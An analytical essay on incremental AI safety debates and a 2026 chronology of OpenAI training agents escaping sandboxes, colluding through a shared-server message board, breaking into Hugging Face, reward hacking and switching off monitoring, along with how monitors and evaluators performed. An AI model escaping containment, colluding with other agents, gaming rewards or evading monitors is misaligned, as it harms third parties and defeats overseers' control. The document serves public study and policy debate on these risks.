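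One proponent of incremental safety work recommends defence in depth, in which several imperfect safeguards cover each other's gaps. He does not believe that one brilliant idea will make AI safe. If four safeguards each miss a tenth of dangerous failures, independently of one another, only one failure in 10,000 gets past them all. But if all four miss the same failures, one in ten still gets through. A system trying to escape control might look for a weakness that the safeguards share, so developers need safeguards that work in different ways.

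Barak also thinks detection matters more than prevention when the danger is serious. A model that refuses to help someone build a weapon leaves that person free to try again, and a single success is enough. If the company also watches for suspicious requests, the person has to escape notice every time. If a monitor catches only 5 per cent of such requests, at random, and the plan needs 50 of them, the chance of catching the person at least once is about 92 per cent. Monitoring also shows developers what people are doing with their systems, which is the second step of the loop. Barak admits that it threatens privacy and could help governments control their citizens.

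Barak's most contentious claim is that humanity could survive a misaligned superintelligence. He argues that the damage an enemy can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea's weapons would have let it dominate the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Like Karnofsky, Barak expects aligned AIs to keep order if they have far more computing power than misaligned ones. He concedes that humanity would be doomed if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy us, so his argument fails for a hard take-off in which a single project gets far ahead of everyone else.

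It also assumes that most of the AIs on the defending side are aligned. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, worries that alignment could be so hard that all of them are misaligned. In its fictional scenario *AI 2027*, China and the United States each rely on a misaligned AI for protection against the other, and the two AIs make a deal.

### Resilience and the reply to it

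Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. They think most of the danger comes from how people use AI, and that organisations will give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put a similar machine in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor know that a system might deceive its testers, but they regard deception as an engineering problem and expect that better AI will also help people detect it.

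Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, a society's ability to absorb a shock and keep working. After the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers to interrupt trading. Similarly, email filters and secure browsers protect people against fraudulent messages, whether a person or a machine wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because they think it is hard to enforce and leaves society unprepared when it fails.

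The AI Futures Project answered them in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Its staff agree that progress will be continuous, but they expect it to become extremely fast. They point out that the slope of Mount Everest is also continuous, but dangerous to ski down.

They also think the most reckless users will set the pace of adoption. Hospitals have been slow to buy specialised AI, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X after an update that its developers had evidently not tested properly. They briefly withdrew it, then released it again. The incident partly supports both sides. The failure was obvious and the company could switch the system off, as incremental safety requires, but the company did not do the careful testing that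 Narayanan and Kapoor expect before release.

A more serious difficulty is that an AI company can use its own systems for research without releasing them, so hospitals, regulators and cautious customers do not slow this work. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI cannot become good at most real work without real-world experience, which takes time to get. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so an AI that learned as efficiently as people do would not need decades. One reader objected that teenagers may rely on evolved reflexes and skills that a machine would lack. But a system might need very little experience of hospitals to become good at AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

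The AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring and restricting AI can work while systems are close to human level, and that this could buy time for something better. But it compares a hostile superintelligence to Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. A good password keeps out ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence service, and states that face one also need loyal agents of their own, which for AI means alignment. Resilience still helps, because a society with better computer security would give any escaped system fewer easy targets, but the comparison limits how far resilience can replace control over what AI systems try to do.

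In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor recalled that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines in the internet's early years. People responded with automated testing, quicker software repairs and rewards for reporting faults, without restricting access to computers. Tools that find faults far faster than any person have been freely available for years and have become important to defence.

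But they do not expect the transition to advanced AI to go smoothly by default, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They also admit that governments have done little to build resilience, which needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. They think nonproliferation can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most, because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. They therefore argue for investing in defences immediately. A few months would still be valuable if defenders used them well.

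### Using human-level AI to prepare for stronger AI

Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* relies on a period in which AI is roughly as capable as people. At first, developers would only have to make these systems safe enough to use, which might take only fairly basic precautions. They could then run many copies to do alignment research, improve computer security and look for signs of danger in other AIs. People would not have to know in advance how to align a superintelligence, because they would have a great deal of help from AI by the time they had to do it.

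The plan depends on how long that period lasts. If a company ran 100,000 copies of an AI that each worked as fast as a person, they would do more than 8,000 years of work in a month and about 800 in three days. But people would need to check the results before relying on them, and they could not check 800 years of research in three days. They would have to trust the AI's own assessment of whether it was safe to continue. A hard take-off therefore makes the plan much weaker, even with plenty of automated labour.

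Barak rejects a version of this plan in which developers build an AI scientist, let it solve alignment and only then deploy powerful AI. He doesn't expect a gap between those stages, because AI abilities are uneven and many companies compete. By the time a truly superhuman safety researcher exists, he expects people to be using AI widely in dangerous settings already. An AI scientist would also need to browse the web and use other people's software, which would give attackers ways to manipulate it. Its discoveries would be of limited use without the means to apply them, just as finding a bug in a phone's software helps little if the manufacturer can't securely send out a fix.

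He would instead commit a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power to safety at every stage. Karnofsky's plan is compatible with this. It can work without a single brilliant discovery or a clean break between research and deployment, as long as AI helps with safety early enough and companies devote enough of its labour to it.

### Building it sooner, or slowing it down

Some supporters of gradual progress think it would be safest to build powerful AI soon, provided that the take-off is slow, because they worry about a stock of unused computing power. If developers find the right algorithms while advanced chips are scarce, they have to wait for more chips before going much further, which gives people time to learn. If they find them twenty years later, when chips are plentiful, they could run the new system on a vast scale at once and make a sudden leap. Barrett and Baum reported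 a similar suggestion about building a seed AI early.

The argument is weaker if companies make so many chips because of AI development. In that case, hurrying also leads companies to make the chips sooner, and slowing down reduces the number that could be used after a later discovery. Hurrying also leaves less time for alignment research and new institutions, and it doesn't stop better software from producing a leap on existing chips.

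The AI Futures Project instead proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open about their work and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). More time between steps gives people more opportunity to find and correct faults. But the worry about unused chips applies to a delay as well. If factories kept producing chips while research stood still, the eventual take-off could be faster, so an agreement to slow research would work better if it also covered computing power, as MIRI's draft does.

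### A smooth take-off that still ends badly

Incremental safety work could eventually fail even if nothing goes badly wrong for years. Suppose AI improves smoothly, the first powerful systems treat people fairly well, defences stay ahead of attacks, and an agreement protects the Earth. The systems still compete for resources and build successors, and those that pursue resources most strongly will tend to have the most successors. Within a few decades, machines indifferent to human beings could displace them without any single disaster.

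A small difference in growth rates could be enough for greedy AIs to outnumber the rest. Suppose that 1 per cent of AIs are greedy and their numbers grow by 20 per cent a year, while the rest grow by 10 per cent. The greedy ones become the majority after about 53 years. If machines can copy and redesign themselves so quickly that everything happens a hundred times faster, it takes about six months. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a take-off that looks smooth to the machines could still be far too quick for people to correct.

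People who make this argument say that someone must build a lasting safeguard early, while those who care about human beings still have most of the power, because a temporary safeguard only postpones the problem. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to 63 per cent over a century.

One reply is that intelligent machines would foresee this outcome and agree to prevent it. Those who raise the objection accept that such an agreement would solve the problem, but only if the machines reach it before competition eliminates the ones that want it. Another reply is that AI systems, and the successors they build, may keep the right goals even if developers never prove that they are aligned, but people could not count on such luck.

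Defenders of muddling through also distrust the proposed alternative, a permanent safeguard strong enough to restrain every AI. Nobody who saw an early steam engine in 1712 could have planned for electricity, nuclear weapons and the internet, and trying to set a permanent course then would probably have done harm. A permanent safeguard would also give somebody enormous power, and the people best placed to take that power today might abuse it. These are serious objections to designing the final safeguard now, but they do not remove the need for one, and the defenders do not claim that muddling through is safe.

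Incremental safety work is useful on either view, since people have to survive the early stages before they can build anything permanent. But the risk has to keep falling after that, which probably requires both repairs to individual systems and institutions that can restrain the most powerful ones.

### Measures worth taking at either speed

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with three of the people behind *AI 2027*. They agree that alignment is unsolved and that nobody should rely on it as the only defence. They also support several practical measures, most of which would be useful whether take-off is slow or fast.

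| Measure | Use in a slow take-off | Use in a fast take-off |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits during and after training | Find faults to correct in the next system | May show that a company is close to a dangerous leap |
| Protection for whistleblowers, and reports of safety incidents | Spread lessons from one company to others | Make a secret project harder to hide |
| Technical experts in government | Help officials write sensible rules | Help officials recognise the danger in time to act |
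| Keeping AI from controlling critical systems such as nuclear weapons and data centres | Limits the damage from errors | Removes some easy routes to power |
| Alignment research | Makes ordinary systems more reliable | Improves the goals that a system has when the leap begins |

An audit a year before a take-off could lead a government to halt the project, although a six-week audit could not stop a take-off that lasts three days. Keeping AI away from critical systems might not hold back a superintelligence for long, but it would be foolish to give AI control of those systems in advance.

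The two groups also agree that rapid improvement inside one company would be dangerous if the company kept it secret. They want information about new abilities, safety tests and accidents to reach the public quickly. They can ask companies to report how much of their research AI is doing without first settling whether an intelligence explosion is likely.

They disagree more about measures that reduce one danger but may worsen another. Narayanan and Kapoor would make powerful AI widely available, partly through models that anyone can download, so that defenders can use it and no company gains too much power. They admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A government that wants to be able to change course therefore has reason to test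 each model before its developer releases it, and to delay the release if the tests suggest that AI could soon improve itself without human help.

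## How incremental safety measures fared in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's systems misbehaved several times in 2026 while they were still weak enough for people to stop them. The warnings came early enough, but OpenAI was slow to act on them, and two of its corrections did not last.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed some of it | It did not stop the activity | The agents carried on in June |
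| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in a cybersecurity test | Staff on call advised that the test could continue | The agents overloaded a shared server, which failed on 4 July |
| 5–6 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of the server | It took the server offline, repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July | Agents reached the internet again on 8 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | It noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, disclosed its role on 21 July and paused some training for two weeks | Another model escaped on 20 September |
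| 20 September | A model in training reached an outside chatbot | It paused its most advanced training for 11 days and looked for other weaknesses | Training resumed on 1 October without live internet access |

### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* begins its account on 8 May, when an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files from the internet. The agent had no internet access, so the task was impossible, but it kept looking for a way to get the files. On 12 May, another agent that needed a missing file left a note on a shared server asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the server gradually became an unplanned message board. By 26 May, agents were using what they learned there to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time, more than six weeks before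 the break-in at Hugging Face.

The alert of 27 June gave OpenAI a better chance. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and saw that agents were passing messages through the server, but the people on call did not think they had to stop the test and decided to carry on. The detector had worked, so a better one would not have helped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's report that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

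When the server failed in July, OpenAI cancelled the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they had used. But the people leading the response still did not know how important the message board was, and the repairs did not change the agents' behaviour. During the weeks when the board existed, OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the later break-in. A day after the tests restarted, its agents found a new way to leave messages and another route to the internet.

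The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the break-in. Agents that could not find a solution looked for one elsewhere, and guessed that Hugging Face might have it.

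Greenblatt (2026), summarising an outside inquiry he carried out with two colleagues, described a wasteful effort by about 1,200 agents. Within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on every task in the test, but they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. They were working from a published description of the program. OpenAI's own version did not check how an agent had reached its answer, so the break-in gained them nothing.

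Hugging Face lost four private code repositories and some internal data. It found that the agents had reached no customer content except five datasets that seemed related to the tests, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The intrusion was serious, but the company could recover from it.

The break-in also arose from a safety measure. OpenAI runs tests like ExploitGym to find out which safeguards a model needs before release, and it switches some safeguards off during these tests to measure the model's full abilities. The remaining limits were too weak for this system.

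### Whether the cause was an old one

OpenAI blames the break-in mainly on reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend. Researchers have long known about this problem. OpenAI gives the example of a program from about ten years ago that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to collect the same targets over and over without finishing.

This supports the view that weak systems can reveal problems that matter in stronger ones. It also shows how long a known problem can last. OpenAI says it has invested heavily in finding and fixing reward hacks, but the hacks it sees have become more complex as models have improved. During one training run that contributed to the model behind the break-in, agents increasingly probed the systems around them. Training reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to do the same in tests.

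Stronger models can also fail in new ways. In an account of another model, OpenAI wrote that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their test environment, but the new one often kept trying and looked for ways around them. Anyone who had tested the environment only with the earlier models could have concluded that it was secure.

OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them. Unlike the repairs in early July, these changes address the behaviour itself. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to check whether such remedies reliably address the root causes of an incident. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

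### Whether a later jump would give a warning

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators agreed, but wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get".

People survived this warning, but that does not show that a later jump would give one. Nobody could study an AI failure that left no one able to respond, so the record will always consist of failures that people survived. The incident does little to settle whether a fatal leap will come in 2030, because people who expect one and people who expect none could both have predicted a survivable break-in in 2026.

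The agents were also easy to find because they overloaded a server, left messages where staff could read them, and described their plans in the reasoning they wrote as they worked. A system that had suddenly become far more capable might do none of these things.

The incident is more informative about how people respond to a warning. OpenAI made its first repairs on 5 July, about 40 days after the first sightings in late May. In the second episode, an alert exposed the agents 11 days after they returned to the internet. A soft take-off would leave time for delays like these, but a hard take-off could be over before the response began.

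### The August pause and the September escape

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success. OpenAI paused it because of the break-in and because of early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller runs and tests continued.

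OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This is evidence against the claim that competition makes it impossible for any company to slow down by itself. But the pause lasted only two weeks, and OpenAI alone decided when it began and ended. It does not show that a company would accept a year's delay while its rivals carried on.

OpenAI used the time to separate its systems more thoroughly and to extend its monitoring. It had previously focused its monitoring on the training runs and uses it considered most dangerous, and had not monitored the tests that led to the break-in. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which its stronger models use tools. The monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers.

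The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a serious problem. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they cannot, they should pause the activity. An hour is a great improvement on 11 days, but Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the intruding agent took between 9 and 13 July, an average of at least 140 an hour. OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually shut systems down automatically. A faster take-off would increase the need for automatic shutdown but leave people less time to notice that it had failed.

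By 20 September, OpenAI was training its most advanced models again, in an environment it had designed to be offline. A configuration error let one of them reach an outside chatbot. In a later lawsuit against the company, California alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but that the run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, monitoring had become much faster, but the human response still fell short of the standard OpenAI had set a month earlier.

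The second escape did far less damage than the first, and OpenAI found it far sooner. Supporters of incremental safety would expect this when people learn from a failure. But despite the August improvements, a model reached the internet less than five weeks after OpenAI announced them.

During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents look for ways out. In ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company says that they found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. They did find many weaknesses. After the July incident, OpenAI had kept some outside connections for purposes such as logging and authentication, presumably because it thought them safe enough. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found faults in almost all of these services.

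Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Models in training now practise on saved copies of web pages, but it is too early to say whether this correction will keep working. Outsiders did not learn about the restart until 23 October, so they might also learn late about another escape.

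OpenAI has also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November. The company now requires a safety review before employees can use a research model, and another before the model goes to customers. Holding back a model protects customers but offers less protection against a take-off inside the company.

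### What monitoring and other partial measures achieved

OpenAI later checked whether safeguards it already had would have prevented the break-in. Its current monitors, which read the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the result may overstate how well the monitors would detect something unfamiliar. An alert would also have been useless if the people on call had again decided to let the test continue.

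In another experiment, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT. The models' tendency to attack the systems around them fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

A single safeguard can make it much less likely that AI agents escape from a test without being enough for a company that runs such tests all the time. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,200 agents take a test and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of breaking out. At least one will almost certainly succeed, and it may then tell the others how. If a safeguard cuts each agent's chance to 0.01 per cent, the chance that any of them succeeds falls to about 11 per cent. Over ten tests of the same size, however, the chance of at least one escape is about 70 per cent.

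The agents also retained some of their training in good behaviour. A few read the message board, decided that the others were doing something unethical and refused to take part. Others argued against particular tactics, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. But one agent that stopped because it recognised that an attack on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised went ahead when another agent told it to. The refusals did not prevent the break-in, because enough of the other agents continued.

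Monitoring may become less effective as models improve. OpenAI explains that a model is easier to catch when it states its intention to cheat in its written reasoning. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two disclosures that the state cites in its complaint. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

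This is a more serious problem for incremental safety than any single escape. OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring during training, when it is least sure that a model is aligned, and its case for restarting in October depended partly on being able to monitor what its test agents were doing. Better monitors reduce the risk, but it grows when more capable models reveal less.

### How much outsiders could check

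OpenAI is the main source for most of this history, and it has an interest in how people judge the company. In their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the break-in on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all. They said the company had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

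OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This excluded the warnings in May and June and the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's own network. The investigation could therefore establish much about what the agents did, but not why OpenAI had failed to stop them earlier.

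The investigators also had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt said these agents often left out key details or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. Karnofsky's plan to use human-level AI for safety work would need much more reliable agents.

METR and Redwood also tried a closer arrangement at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, each assigning one researcher. The researchers had deep access to internal code and documents and found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, which the company had the right to redact. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*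 reports that OpenAI says it has repaired all the faults that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

In September, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders see much more. Amodei made Anthropic's commitment in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says the company has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. It is also in early talks with Hugging Face about evaluating its models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

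On 12 September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Two months later, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the largest reinforcement learning run |
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it |
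| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training to find faults and improve alignment |

These are sensible subjects, and they cover several of the summer's failures. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can talk to and must approve the models, documents and researchers that Transluce uses. OpenAI says METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but these restrictions appear in the announcements themselves.

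Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but says the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, in which several AI companies promised to work with outside auditors, and did not mention the stronger promise of 12 September. He hopes these first agreements will lead to fuller access. AI companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to their rivals.

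To help prevent a hard take-off, outside evaluators would also need to be free to report their findings to someone who could intervene. An evaluator who can publish only a redacted summary months later could help other companies learn from a mistake, but could not stop a dangerous training run.

### From promises to a court case

Governments can turn some of these voluntary measures into obligations. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

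Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. The incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. OpenAI has separately told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman responded to the lawsuit by saying that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic has also disclosed incidents of its own.

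If the allegation about unpublished incidents is correct, other developers missed chances to learn from OpenAI's mistakes. Companies that hide failures also look safer than those that report them, which gives every company a reason to report less. A law requiring all companies to report such incidents would weaken this incentive.

In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Bonta complains that the break-in has inspired "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems". He calls the break-in the predictable result of a company culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. This is close to what critics of fatalism recommend, since he treats the failure as something people caused and can correct. But blaming the company's culture does not make the agents less dangerous, because the technology could be hard to control even for a careful company.

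The lawsuit may take a long time, and its penalties look small for a company of OpenAI's size. California is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, they would pay $400,000 between them. A court order would probably have more effect than the fines, because OpenAI could no longer relax the required safeguards whenever it chose. But the order would not bind OpenAI's competitors, and one of them might be the first to automate its research.
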